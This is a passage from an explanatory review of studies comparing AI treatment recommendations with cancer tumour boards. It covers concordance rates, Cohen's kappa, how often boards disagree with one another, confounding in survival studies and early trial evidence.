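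The colorectal results support the same conclusion. The board chose surgery or a similar procedure for nine patients, and Gemini agreed in three of those cases. For the other six, Gemini recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control a cancer rather than cure it. These mismatches are serious because a patient might lose a chance of cure, but together they lower the overall concordance by only two percentage points.

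It is not always clear that the board was right. Palzer and colleagues followed up four patients with bile duct cancer for whom the board had recommended surgery and GPT-5.4 had not. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two patients, who were still alive at the last follow-up. In the other two, they found during the operation that this was not possible, and both patients have since died. Four patients are too few to say whether the board's or the model's recommendations were better.

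In Hyderabad, ChatGPT agreed with the board more on surgery (an average score of 1.55 out of 2) than on drug treatment (1.40), so surgery does not cause the most disagreement everywhere. Agreement was highest on the aim of treatment (1.74). Choosing between cure and control leaves fewer ways to differ than choosing a regimen.

A patient's general health can matter as much as the tumour. In Korea, Watson recommended chemotherapy for some stage II patients whom the board chose to monitor instead, because the patients were frail and had conditions such as dementia or heart failure. Newer models may handle this better. Farzaliyeva and colleagues found that Gemini's agreement with the board did not differ significantly by age, fitness or other illnesses. But they cite an earlier study of 100 patients in which ChatGPT-4 matched the board less often for patients aged 77 or over and those at high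 surgical risk.

For rare tumours and unusual mutations, the models tend to suggest too many treatments. In Augsburg, ChatGPT suggested drugs with weak support, including some backed only by laboratory work, and the board suggested none of these. The problem was worst in three patients, one with glioblastoma (a brain tumour), one with cancer of the oesophagus and one with cancer of unknown origin. ChatGPT proposed several drugs for the patient with glioblastoma, for whom the board proposed none.

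In one case from that study, a patient with stage III rectal cancer had nine mutations, and ChatGPT proposed a drug for each of three mutated genes, EGFR, ALK and JAK1. Its answer included the caveat that the EGFR mutation "hasn't been thoroughly studied". A list of variants of unknown significance should prevent this error. When Schmutz and colleagues repeated the question, ChatGPT was more consistent on this case than on any other, but they also rated its performance lowest here, so getting the same answer three times does not prove that it is right.

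Later versions did better. Schmutz and colleagues retested four cases, including this one, with GPT-4o in August 2025. They scored answers by dividing the number of correct treatments by one more than the total number proposed, so even a perfect answer scores below 1. The average was 0.88, up from 0.5 for the version from a year earlier. When GPT-4o ran in a mode that searches for sources, it no longer suggested any drug with very weak evidence.

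### What access to guidelines changes

The apparent large benefit from guidelines in the colorectal study comes from comparing two different models. Farzaliyeva and colleagues put the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal cancer guidelines, which were about 25 times as long as the patient's data, into Gemini's prompt with every case. MedGemma, a smaller model that Google trained on medical material, received only the patient's data.

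The difference was clearest among the 84 patients for whom the board chose monitoring over further treatment. MedGemma, at its recommended setting, proposed chemotherapy for 49 of them, and Gemini for eight. Two board members judged seven of Gemini's 300 recommendations harmful, compared with 37 of MedGemma's.

Guidelines could plausibly help a model recognise when chemotherapy is unnecessary. But the two models also differ in size and training, and the researchers did not test Gemini without the guidelines, so it is unclear how much of the gap the guidelines explain. GPT-5.4 matched the board in 80% of bile duct cancers without guidelines in its prompt. The HemaGuide test was small, but it used the same language model throughout, so it is better evidence that guidelines help mainly with routine cases.

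A model can also depart from a guideline it has been given. Krollmann and colleagues loaded the relevant guidelines into ChatGPT, ran each case three times and took the majority answer. ChatGPT departed from the German guideline in nine of 30 patients, and in five of those it got the main strategy wrong. The tumour board also departed from the guideline in nine patients, though a board may do so on purpose.

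ChatGPT and the board followed the guideline equally often, but not always for the same patients. Both followed it in 17 cases, only ChatGPT in four, only the board in four, and neither in five. ChatGPT got the main strategy wrong in only one of the four cases where the board alone followed the guideline. A hospital could use such a tool to flag departures from the guideline for discussion if it loads the guideline its own doctors follow. Otherwise, the tool may omit treatments used locally, as Watson did with a stomach cancer regimen in Korea.

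### Breast cancer advice before and after a gene test

Sometimes one missing test result explains most of the disagreement between AI and tumour boards. After surgery for early breast cancer that is hormone receptor-positive and HER2-negative, doctors must decide whether to add chemotherapy to hormone-blocking drugs. Oncotype DX, a test of gene activity in the tumour, helps them decide by giving a recurrence score, with 26 or more meaning high risk.

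*Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*, by Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with doctors for 844 such patients in Italy, 607 from routine care in Naples and 237 from a study at several hospitals. GPT-4o gave its advice twice, first without the score and then with it. The researchers already had the doctors' decisions from both points.

| | Naples, before the test | Naples, after the test | Multi-hospital study, before the test | Multi-hospital study, after the test |
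|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors recommended chemotherapy | 58% | 24% | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-4o recommended chemotherapy | 38% | 24% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o and doctors agreed | 68% | 93% | 70% | 90% |

Agreement was higher with the score because the score largely determines the choice, and GPT-4o and the doctors applied it in much the same way. The 93% therefore shows that GPT-4o can use a clear test result, while the 68% is a better guide to how it compares with doctors when they have to weigh tumour size, grade and lymph nodes themselves.

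When GPT-4o and the doctors disagreed before the test, GPT-4o was not necessarily wrong. In Naples, the doctors changed their recommendation for 44% of patients after seeing the score, while GPT-4o changed its own for 32%. GPT-4o had initially recommended less chemotherapy than the doctors, which was closer to what both recommended after the test. It had no such advantage in the other group, where it changed 40% of its answers and the doctors changed 37% of theirs.

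GPT-4o could not replace the Oncotype DX test. When the researchers asked it to predict the test's score, it classed 37 of 98 high-risk tumours in postmenopausal women in Naples as lower-risk, according to the paper's table (the abstract implies a higher number). It also recommended the test for every patient, but doctors had already ordered it for all of them, so the study could not show whether GPT-4o would recognise a patient who does not need it.

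GPT-4o's references were less reliable than its advice. Buonaiuto and colleagues found no invented facts at the points where it chose a treatment, but up to 28% of cases had at least one faulty reference. Most of the faulty references were on the right topic but did not fit the context. The researchers conclude that reviewers should check the citations separately from the recommendation, since a sound recommendation can come with a reference that does not support it.

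### Rating a plan instead of matching it

A good alternative to the board's plan lowers concordance as much as a bad one. In the Hyderabad study, the investigators preferred ChatGPT's recommendation in 21 of the 35 partial matches and the board's in the other 14. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing oncologists the AI's plan and asking whether it is acceptable.

*Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (Spiess, Zitu and colleagues, 2026) reports clinicians' reviews of OncoBrain, a system that combines general language models with retrieval, a collection of expert treatment plans and a program that screens for invented or unsafe statements. Five specialists, 14 other doctors and eight advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) completed 173 reviews. On a scale of 1 to 5, the three groups gave average scores of 4.6 to 4.7 for agreement with evidence and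 guidelines, and 4.4 to 4.8 for having no safety concerns. The specialists gave a 5 for time saved, while the other two groups gave 3.9 and 3.6.

These scores cannot be compared with concordance rates. The cases were fictional, so no tumour board had decided them. A GPT model drafted them and clinicians edited them to be more realistic. OncoBrain could also ask the clinician for missing details before it wrote a plan, whereas the models in most concordance studies had only the information in the record. The reviewers saw the finished plan with its citations and reasoning, but had no human expert's plan to compare it with.

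Approving a plan that reads well is easier than arriving at the same plan independently. Jo and colleagues noticed that their models' explanations were fluent whether or not the recommendation matched the board's. Ratings also depend on how closely people read. The oncologist in the Brazilian breast cancer study found many errors by checking every claim. An average score can also hide rare dangers. OncoBrain's mean score was 4.4, but at least one review by the 14 doctors gave it the lowest possible mark for safety.

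Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida and the company Oncobrain, Inc. carried out the evaluation, so it was not independent. Four authors list the company as an affiliation. The reviewers were probably authors too, since the paper lists 19 Moffitt physicians and eight advanced practice providers as authors, the same numbers that took part in the review. The paper declares no conflicts of interest.

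## What does agreement with a tumour board show?

Using a concordance rate to judge an AI system assumes that the tumour board's decision is right. Boards often disagree about the same case, so an AI recommendation that differs from one board's may match another's. A match may also reflect a local habit. How much a match shows depends on how much boards agree with one another, which varies greatly with the strength of the evidence.

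### Two German boards and the same 40 patients

*Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* (Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues, 2022) compared the molecular tumour boards in Heidelberg and Berlin. Between 2016 and 2018, both boards had independently discussed 40 patients with advanced cancers and no standard treatment left. A central laboratory sent both boards the same data. For patients with both DNA and RNA results, the data listed a median of 309 molecular changes. Doctors at each site searched databases and papers, graded the evidence and brought a shortlist to the meeting.

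Each board picked out a median of four changes per patient as predictive markers. Heidelberg then proposed a median of three treatments and Berlin two. To compare lists of different lengths, Rieke and colleagues used the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared treatments by the length of the shorter list:

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

Suppose the Heidelberg board proposes immunotherapy, a PARP inhibitor and an mTOR inhibitor, while the Berlin board proposes a PARP inhibitor and an FGFR inhibitor. Each inhibitor is named after the protein it blocks. The boards share one treatment and the shorter list has two, so the overlap is 50%. The mean overlap for the real patients was 66%.

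Adding treatments to the longer list does not lower this score. If Berlin names one drug, and Heidelberg names the same drug and four others, the overlap is 100%. A program that listed every targeted drug on the market would also score 100% against any board that chose from among them. The extra treatments ChatGPT suggested in Augsburg would not lower its overlap coefficient. A stricter measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared treatments by the number of different treatments on the two lists combined. It is 1/4 for the PARP example and 1/5 for the Berlin and Heidelberg example.

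The German boards rarely agreed on drug combinations. Of the 25 that either board recommended, only one was the same at both. Rieke and colleagues suggest that this is because there are many possible combinations and few controlled trials of them. The boards agreed more often on single drugs, and when the marker was supported by clinical studies rather than laboratory work. They agreed less often when the marker was unusually high or low gene activity, for which there are no established cut-offs.

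The boards also agreed less on the markers than on the treatments. Two boards might recommend a PARP inhibitor, one because of a BRCA mutation and the other because of low ATM gene activity. The same can happen between a board and a program, so agreement on the drug does not show that they relied on the same finding. If a repeat test rules out the BRCA mutation, only the recommendation based on that mutation loses its support.

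The 66% applies to difficult cases. Rieke and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of molecular tumour boards, which found 40% and 86% agreement. The 86% comes from Dutch boards that considered an average of 2.6 alterations per patient, in melanoma and lung cancer, where the markers are well studied. Practice has also changed since 2018, and a less formal second review of the German data suggested that the boards would now agree more often.

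Tumour boards also disagree with each other. Jo and colleagues cite studies in which several boards reviewed the same patients with pancreatic cancer and reached different conclusions about whether surgeons could remove the tumour. The language models in their own study did badly in the same area, so some of the models' mismatches may reflect how hard the cases were.

### Japanese hospitals and QA Commons

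The review *Landscape of cancer genomics and precision oncology* describes Japan's system of molecular tumour boards as one of the most standardised in the world, but boards there also disagree. A committee of specialists from the 12 leading hospitals agreed on the ideal treatment for 50 mock cases. The boards at those hospitals then advised on the same cases without seeing the committee's answers. Bando and colleagues report that the boards matched the committee in 62% of cases on average, ranging from 48% at one hospital to 86% at another.

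QA Commons, the Japanese software that proposes treatments from genomic profiling, matched 84% of the same committee's reference answers, about as many as the best hospital did. Results from a separate test of a prototype are grouped by strength of evidence.

| Evidence for the matched treatment | Hospital boards' agreement with the consensus | QA Commons' agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
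| Strong | 88–100% | 91.7% (95% confidence interval 61.5–99.8%) |
| Weak | 18–30% | 87.1% (70.2–96.4%) |
| All 50 mock cases | 62% | 84% |

When the evidence was strong, the software and the boards did about equally well, since there is usually an approval or guideline to find. Nearly all of the software's advantage came from cases with weak evidence. The numbers are small (the percentages and intervals are consistent with 11 of 12 strong-evidence cases and 27 of 31 weak-evidence ones), but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 87% and 30%.

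Much of the evidence these boards weigh is weak. About two-thirds of the gene-matched treatments in Japan are still at the research stage, according to National Cancer Center Japan (2023). In such cases the committee had to decide, for instance, whether an early trial was worth proposing, and another group of specialists could reasonably have decided differently.

Some of the variation comes from missing information rather than different judgement. National Cancer Center Japan reports that the boards' agreement with the consensus rose from 58.7% to 67.9% after a learning programme shared details of trials and other research-stage treatments among them. An AI system that took part reached 88.0%. Software that keeps a current list of trials could plausibly close some of the remaining gap. Bando and colleagues mention that the same board sometimes gave different advice on similar test results,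 which a fixed list would help prevent.

A hospital that installed QA Commons should expect it to match its own board in fewer than 84% of cases. Suppose that each case has one recommendation, the software matches the consensus in 84% of cases and the hospital's board matches it in 62%. Both match the consensus, and so agree with each other, in at least 46% of cases (84 + 62 − 100). They agree in at most 78%, which would happen if the software matched the consensus wherever the board did and gave the same answer as the board in the 16% of cases where the software departed from the consensus. The hospital would therefore see a disagreement in 22% to 54% of its cases.

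The planned 100-case study of QA Commons will use 75 cases with strong evidence and 25 with weak evidence. For strong evidence, the software must score at least 78%, which is 11 percentage points below the hospital boards' average of 89% and equal to the rate of the lowest-scoring board. For weak evidence, it must score above 40%. The investigators will repeat the comparison on the same cases after four months, once the reference has had at least one update.

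The reference answers and the software are not independent. The Academia Assembly, a group of specialists mainly from Japan's designated cancer genomics hospitals, will write the reference answers. It also keeps a monthly "Consensus List" of matched drugs and trials. Genomedia, the software's developer, will load information from that list into QA Commons before the test. A high score would show that the software applies the list correctly to individual patients, but it would show little about whether the list's choices are good, especially where the evidence is weak.

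No results from the study seem to have appeared by early December 2026. AMED, Japan's medical research agency, found Genomedia's project roughly on schedule in an undated mid-term review, *医工連携イノベーション推進事業（開発・事業化事業） 中間評価結果*, and recommended that it continue. The agency also asked the company to work closely with medical societies to avoid delays, because treatment-planning software of this kind is new in Japan.

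### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, has this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the following invented example, a board and an AI system each choose chemotherapy for 72 of 100 patients, and they agree on 80.

| | Board chooses chemotherapy | Board chooses something else | Total |
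|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses chemotherapy | 62 | 10 | 72 |
| AI chooses something else | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

If the AI's choices were unrelated to the board's, both would choose chemotherapy in 0.72 × 0.72 = 51.8% of cases and something else in 0.28 × 0.28 = 7.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 59.7%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597), or about 0.50, which means that the observed agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

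A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would match the board for 72 of the 100 patients. Its chance agreement is also 72%, so its kappa is 0. Its raw concordance is only eight points lower than that of the AI in the table, but it never matches the board on the 28 patients who were recommended something else, whereas the AI matches on 18 of them.

In the study by Jo and colleagues, giving every patient the same answer would have done almost as well as GPT-4o. The separate scores for each treatment are therefore more informative than overall concordance or kappa, for example to a surgeon deciding whether to use the model. The F1 score for surgery, which runs from 0 to 1, falls both when a model misses patients the board sent for surgery and when it proposes surgery for patients the board did not send. GPT-4o scored 0.84 for chemotherapy but only 0.52 for surgery.

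A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each choice is. If the board and the AI agreed on 80% of patients, kappa would be 0.60 if each chose chemotherapy for half the patients, but −0.11, slightly worse than chance, if each chose it for 90%. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* reports a low kappa between experts who answered simple questions about records from a public US database, because so many of the answers were negative that chance agreement was high. Kappas from hospitals with different mixes of patients are therefore hard to compare, and studies should report the full table of choices alongside kappa.

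Unweighted kappa also counts all disagreements equally. Weighted versions can count missed surgery as worse than a different chemotherapy regimen, but someone has to choose the weights.

### When equal disagreement hides unequal harm

Two advisers who each depart from the board's plan for ten patients in a hundred both have 90% concordance, even if their departures carry different risks. One might propose an equivalent regimen for all ten patients. The other might do so for six, but for the remaining four propose a drug that could damage the heart.

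The myeloma study measured this difference. It tested answers to questions about patients' records, not treatment plans, but the questions covered facts and criteria that treatment decisions depend on. The researchers asked five questions about each of 100 patients from a Munich hospital. Some questions needed a single fact, while others required applying criteria to documents written years apart. Two oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. That left 469 questions with a reference answer.

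An agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b matched the reference in an average of 79.6% of cases over ten runs. The same model scored 75.8% when the researchers simply gave it as much of the record as would fit. The haematologist graded all 115 mismatches from one of the agent's runs.

| What the haematologist found | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Clinically significant error by the agent | 33 |
| Clinically insignificant error by the agent | 24 |
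| Both answers defensible | 39 |
| Agent right, reference wrong | 11 |
| Agent partly correct | 6 |
| Technical failure | 2 |

In 50 of the 115 mismatches, the agent's answer was either defensible or better than the reference, but all 50 lower its concordance rate.

The agent made errors on 57 of the 469 questions (12.2%). The two oncologists had disagreed about as often, on 64 questions (13.6%), not counting answers that meant the same thing. Of the agent's errors, 33 (57.8%) were clinically significant, compared with 12 (18.8%) of the oncologists' disagreements, so the similar overall rates do not show that the agent is as reliable as a specialist.

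The comparison probably makes the agent look better than it should, because the researchers compared the oncologists' answers with each other but the agent's with the settled reference. When two oncologists disagree, at least one is usually right. If one was right every time, their 938 answers contained 12 significant errors, a rate of 1.3% against the agent's 7.0%. The oncologists' true rate must be somewhat higher, because this calculation leaves out mistakes that both made.

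Concordance was also a poor guide to which questions led to significant errors. It fell from 86.1% on the simplest questions to 65.1% on the hardest, but significant errors were about equally common on both (14 of 200 and 7 of 90). In half of the mismatches on the hardest questions, both answers were defensible. A hospital that looked only at concordance might check the hard questions closely and trust the agent on the easy ones, and it would then miss many of the significant errors.

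The grading was limited because one haematologist had drafted the questions, settled the oncologists' disagreements and judged the agent's errors, and knew which answers came from the agent. A second oncologist regraded 46 of the mismatches without seeing the original grades, and the two agreed well on severity (kappa 0.80). It is uncertain whether treatment plans would show the same pattern. They might, since the few colorectal cases in which Gemini proposed palliative chemotherapy instead of surgery were among the most serious mismatches in that study.

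### The argument over concordance as a measure

Most researchers use concordance because it has practical advantages. A hospital already has hundreds of past board decisions, so a team can test a new model within weeks, without exposing any patient to its advice. Measuring survival instead takes years, and nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the other plan. The board's decision is also what the patient would have received without the software, so every mismatch is a case where the AI might change the patient's care.

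There is a good case for using concordance where the evidence is strong. Japanese boards nearly always matched the consensus on such cases, so a program that often fails to match it is probably making mistakes. If the aim is to make advice more uniform across a country, as it is for QA Commons, agreement with a national consensus directly measures progress towards that aim.

Agreement between boards may be linked to patient benefit. In the German study, patients who received a treatment recommended by both boards lived longer than those whose treatment was recommended by one board or neither. But the analysis included only 34 patients, and those with well-understood mutations were more likely to get both matching recommendations and an effective drug. Rieke and colleagues urge caution about the result.

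The main objection is that concordance cannot show that an AI system is better than the board. If the software finds a suitable trial that the board overlooked, the study counts this as an error. This matters more as software improves, because a larger share of the remaining mismatches will be cases where the board was wrong or both answers were acceptable. Jo and colleagues accept that a board's decision is not a single correct answer and also reflects local practice and the patient's circumstances.

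Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In most of these studies, the model receives a summary of the same reports that the board used. If the pathology report wrongly lists mismatch repair as intact, neither will recommend immunotherapy, and the study will count this as a success. If the software agrees very closely with one hospital's board on cases where boards usually differ, it may have learned that hospital's preferences, as Watson did from Memorial Sloan Kettering.

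Averaging agreement across different kinds of board also causes confusion. The systematic review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* keeps studies of molecular tumour boards separate from its concordance results for ordinary boards, because the two kinds of board do different work. It still describes Berman's retrieval system as having "high sensitivity" relative to the board's consensus, although only 32% of the treatments in Berman's own study matched the board's recommendation.

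On balance, concordance is most useful for rejecting bad systems. Low agreement on cases with a clear standard treatment is a good reason not to use a program, but high agreement on them is only a minimum requirement. When the evidence for treatment is weak, neither a high nor a low figure means much unless the study also shows how often boards agree with one another.

### What a better test would report

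A better test would be to send each case to several boards that work independently, and give the AI system the same information. Researchers could then compare the AI's agreement with each board to the boards' agreement with one another. If three boards choose the same operation and the AI proposes chemotherapy, the difference needs an explanation, but a fourth answer from the AI is unsurprising when the boards themselves give three different ones.

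Specialists who sat on none of the boards would then rate all the plans without knowing which came from the AI. Someone would first have to rewrite the plans in a common format, because a long, fluent answer with citations is easy to recognise as the AI's. The raters would mark each plan as acceptable or not, and grade any error by the harm it could do. Rating the boards' plans in the same way matters as much as rating the AI's, because without the boards' error rate, readers couldn't tell whether a 4% rate of serious errors by the AI was better or worse.

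The results should also be separate for strong and weak evidence. The table shows invented results for 100 cases of each kind.

| Evidence | Agreement between boards | Agreement of AI with boards | Serious errors in boards' plans | Serious errors in AI's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 92% | 90% | 1% | 4% |
| Weak | 40% | 42% | 3% | 3% |
| All cases | 66% | 66% | 2% | 3.5% |

The AI agrees with the tumour board about as often overall as another board does, but it makes four times as many serious errors on routine cases, where a reviewer is perhaps least likely to look for them. Its low agreement on cases with weak evidence does not indicate a fault.

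Existing studies include parts of this design. The QA Commons study will separate strong from weak evidence and repeat the test, but its main measure is still agreement with one consensus. The myeloma study graded severity and had two oncologists answer every question.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTumorBoard*, built a test from 611 cases in tumour board meetings posted on YouTube. They score how closely a model's answer matches the specialist's, and also report critical errors and unsupported claims. Among nine models that answered specialists' questions, critical-error rates ranged from 5.6% to 43.5% and unsupported-claim rates from 10.0% to 74.5%. When models simulated a whole meeting, the best scored 2.78 out of 5 for agreement with the real board's conclusions.

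The recordings also show how a board reached its decision. In one case, a specialist proposed more radiation to the area where a patient's prostate had been. The radiation oncologist pointed out that the area had already received 71.8 Gy, a full course of treatment, and the board chose monitoring instead. A test that compares only final plans cannot show whether a model accounted for the earlier dose or reached the same answer by luck. But Li and colleagues still have only one board's answer per case, and they use another language model for scoring.

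Sending 200 cases to two additional boards would take up specialists' already scarce time and cost about €85,000 at the €212 per case found in Sweden, before paying the raters. That is a modest sum for a product that many hospitals may use.

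## Do patients treated with AI advice do better?

Nobody knows yet. As of early December 2026, no randomised trial appears to have shown that patients live longer or have fewer side effects when their doctors receive AI treatment recommendations. The closest evidence comes from a Korean cancer registry and a Ukrainian hospital study. Groups of patients differed in both, but probably at least partly for reasons other than the AI advice.

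### Survival in 13,614 Korean patients

*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 13,614 people diagnosed between 2008 and 2020 with the most common cancer that starts in the liver. In March 2025 the researchers gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 the patients' data and the treatment guidelines of the time, and asked for the single best treatment for each person. Two liver specialists checked whether each recommendation matched the kind of treatment the patient had received, which doctors had chosen years earlier without these models.

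The models matched the treatment in only about three cases out of ten. The registry did not record where in the liver a tumour lay, which often decides whether a surgeon can remove it. The researchers also gave the models the patients' data as rows in a spreadsheet and asked them to add a column of treatments, so the models may have applied a crude rule to the whole table.

Each hazard ratio below is the death rate of patients whose treatment matched the AI's advice divided by the death rate of the other patients, adjusted for recorded differences between the two groups. A ratio below 1 means the matched patients died at a lower rate.

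| Model | Treatment matched | Early stage (95% confidence interval) | Intermediate stage | Advanced stage (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 31.1% | 0.74 (0.67–0.83) | 1.01 | 1.65 (1.52–1.79) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 32.7% | 0.90 (0.82–0.99) | 1.15 | 1.59 (1.47–1.71) |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.8% | 0.85 (0.77–0.94) | 1.06 | 1.48 (1.37–1.61) |

Differences between the patients could explain both the apparent benefit of the advice in early-stage cancer and its apparent harm in advanced-stage cancer, so the figures don't prove that it saves lives or causes deaths.

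### Confounding by liver function

Many people with liver cancer already have a damaged liver. Doctors are less likely to operate on these patients, because they may not survive losing more liver tissue. The damage also shortens their lives whatever treatment they receive. Liver function is therefore a confounder, because it affects both whether the treatment matches the AI's advice and how long the patient lives.

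In early disease, ChatGPT's most common mismatch was to recommend surgery for patients who had received a milder treatment. Of these patients, 843 had received chemoembolisation, which delivers chemotherapy through the artery that feeds the tumour and then blocks it, and 839 had received heat treatment to destroy the tumour. Patients whose treatment did not match ChatGPT's recommendation were about three years older on average. They also had less albumin (3.78 against 4.08 g/dL), a protein that the liver makes, and fewer platelets, both signs of a weaker liver.

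An invented example shows how large the resulting gap can be. Suppose an AI recommends surgery for all 1,000 patients, and survival depends only on the condition of the liver, not on the treatment.

| Liver function | Patients | Had surgery, as the AI advised | Had another treatment | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 500 | 100 | 80% |
| Poor | 400 | 50 | 350 | 40% |

Of the 550 patients who had surgery, 420 (76%) are alive after five years, compared with 220 (49%) of the 450 who had another treatment. Operating on all 1,000 would not have saved any more lives, even though patients whose treatment matched the AI's advice seem to do far better. In reality, it might have killed some patients with poor liver function.

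In advanced disease, the confounding instead favours patients whose treatment differed from the models' advice. The models mostly followed the guidelines and recommended drugs or supportive care, but doctors often gave chemoembolisation to patients who were strong enough for it. Patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's advice lived longer, as expected, because they had better liver function and only 23.7% of them had cancer that had spread beyond the liver, compared with 62.4% of patients whose treatment matched the advice.

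Yang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, and the gaps shrank. For ChatGPT, the early-stage hazard ratio was 0.63 before adjustment and 0.74 or 0.85 afterwards, depending on the method. The advanced-stage ratio fell from 2.27 to 1.65 or 1.51. Adjustment cannot remove the effect of factors the registry did not record, such as whether a surgeon could reach the tumour or what the patient wanted. Among patients who had the same treatment, those for whom the AI would have recommended it did not consistently live longer, although one might expect them to if the AI were good at picking the right patients for it. The researchers describe their results as associations and call for prospective trials.

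The same weakness affects much of the earlier research. Vadher, Baraiya and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Chemotherapy Regimen Selection and Its Effects on Clinical Outcomes*, found 15 studies of AI-guided treatment choice and rated none of them as having a low risk of bias. Several compared patients who happened to receive the treatment a model would have advised with patients who did not. In one breast cancer study, patients whose treatment matched the model's advice died at about half the rate of the others, a suspiciously large difference for a choice about chemotherapy. Vadher and colleagues still conclude that the findings "consistently support" AI as an aid to decisions, which seems too generous. Reanalyses of randomised trials, like those of the image-based prostate tests, are more convincing because patients were assigned the drug at random.

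### The Ukrainian study of 728 patients

Doctors in Ukraine used AI advice for current patients. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, report on 728 people at four regional cancer hospitals between 2023 and 2025. A tumour board alone planned treatment for 226 patients, AI alone for 206, and a board with AI for 147. For the other 149, a surgeon, gynaecologist or family doctor from a general or rural hospital used the AI without a board.

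The software gives a language model the patient's data and the relevant US guidelines, then has the model check its own recommendation against the guidelines. If the model scores the agreement below 80%, the software withholds the recommendation. The paper names GPT-5.1 Thinking as the model, but OpenAI released it in November 2025, after data collection had ended, so it is unclear which model the software used for these patients.

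In the main result, the diagnosis or treatment plan changed within six months for 57 of 203 patients (28.08%) with the board alone, 48 of 197 (24.4%) with AI alone and 19 of 129 (14.73%) with both. The difference between the first and last groups is unlikely to be due to chance. But the counts are inconsistent. In the group with both the board and AI, 20 patients had a change of treatment plan, so the total for either change should be at least 20, not 19. If the figures instead count patients whose diagnosis and treatment plan both changed, the board-only total of 57 is impossible, because only 37 of those patients had a new diagnosis.

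The paper does not explain how patients were assigned to the groups or compare the groups' cancers or stages. If the hospitals tended to use AI with the board for simpler cases, those plans would have changed less often anyway. In the AI group, the board also discussed patients again when it disagreed with the AI. A second discussion might have improved the plans even without AI.

The study excluded anyone over 60 and anyone who had a serious second illness, previous cancer treatment, a relapse or doubts about AI. The patients' mean age was 37.6, which is unusually young for a group in which lung cancer was the most common diagnosis. The study therefore provides little evidence about the older, sicker patients for whom boards most need help.

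Some patients also left the study because they later met an exclusion criterion. A relapse or a new illness would normally change the treatment plan, so removing these patients could hide changes. Hidden changes probably do not explain the whole difference. Even if all 18 patients missing from the combined group had a change and none of the 23 missing from the board-only group did, the rates would only be equal, at about 25%.

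Fewer changes to a treatment plan may not mean better care. A change suggests a failure if the first diagnosis was wrong, but good doctors also change plans when a tumour stops responding, a side effect becomes dangerous or the patient has second thoughts. Doctors might also stick with a failing plan longer because both the board and the AI had endorsed it. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan did not analyse the reasons for the changes or report survival, tumour response or side effects. For the 149 patients without a board, they report only the doctors' decision times and opinions of the software.

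The time saving is more plausible. The average time to a recommendation, including preparation, fell from 36.9 minutes with the board alone to 29.2 minutes with the board and the AI together (though the separate times for preparation and decision add up to 31.8). The board's decision took 4.9 minutes instead of 15.6. It is unclear whether the board decided faster because it was better prepared or because it discussed cases less carefully.

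### From a recommendation to a benefit

A recommendation can help only if the patient receives the treatment and it works. Most recommendations from ordinary tumour boards are carried out, but this is not true of molecular tumour boards. *Critical evaluation of molecular tumour board outcomes* (Scheiter, Hierl and colleagues, 2022) followed 251 patients at Regensburg in Germany. The board recommended a treatment for 125 of them, and 47 of those (37.6%) received it. Seven had a partial response.

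The figures from Erlangen, also in Germany, are similar. In *Determinants Affecting the Clinical Implementation of a Molecularly Informed Molecular Tumor Board*, Tögel, Schubart and colleagues (2023) found that 44 of 139 patients with a recommendation (31.7%) received the treatment. The other 95 did not, mainly because they received a different treatment (30 patients), their health worsened (22), they died (9) or their cancer was stable for the time being (7). The true rate could be higher or lower, because the hospital lost track of 222 of its 554 patients.

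These boards mostly see people who have nearly run out of standard treatments. At Regensburg, almost all the recommended treatments were outside the drugs' approved uses, and some insurers refused to pay. Patients who received them lived for a median of 11.9 months after the board met, compared with 13.1 months for those who had other treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treatments backed by the strongest evidence held the cancer back for longer (6.3 months compared with 2.8), but these patients did not live longer either. Doctors chose who got which treatment, so these comparisons could also be confounded.

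If software produced 50 extra recommendations at Regensburg, and they fared like the existing ones, about 19 patients would receive the treatment and three would respond. The real number might be lower, since the extra recommendations would probably rest on weaker evidence.

Speed could matter more, because about a third of the Erlangen patients who missed treatment did so because of illness or death. According to DKFZ, HemaGuide completes a molecular analysis in under a minute on average, which often takes specialists several hours. But Regensburg patients waited a median of 28 days between enrolment and the board's discussion, and much of that was presumably laboratory time, which such software cannot shorten.

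### What the randomised trials measure

The largest randomised trial with results tested prompting oncologists to consider clinical trials for their patients. In *Clinical trial notifications triggered by artificial intelligence-detected cancer progression*, Mazor, Farhat and colleagues randomly divided 20,707 patients at one academic cancer centre into two groups. In the first group, they used AI to identify patients whose scan reports showed that their cancer was growing and who would probably need a new treatment. These patients' oncologists then received a list of trials that matched the tumour's genes. Oncologists of patients in the control group received nothing.

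AI advice made no clear difference to how many patients joined a treatment trial. Over 17 months, 2.20% of the intervention group joined one, compared with 2.03% of the control group (a difference of 0.18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.58). Errors in the list of patients are probably not the main reason, because the study design included a step in which staff confirmed that the cancer had progressed and ruled out patients with common barriers to joining (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Deep clinical trajectory modeling to optimize accrual to cancer clinical trials*). The oncologists may already have known about the trials, or the patients may not have wanted to take part.

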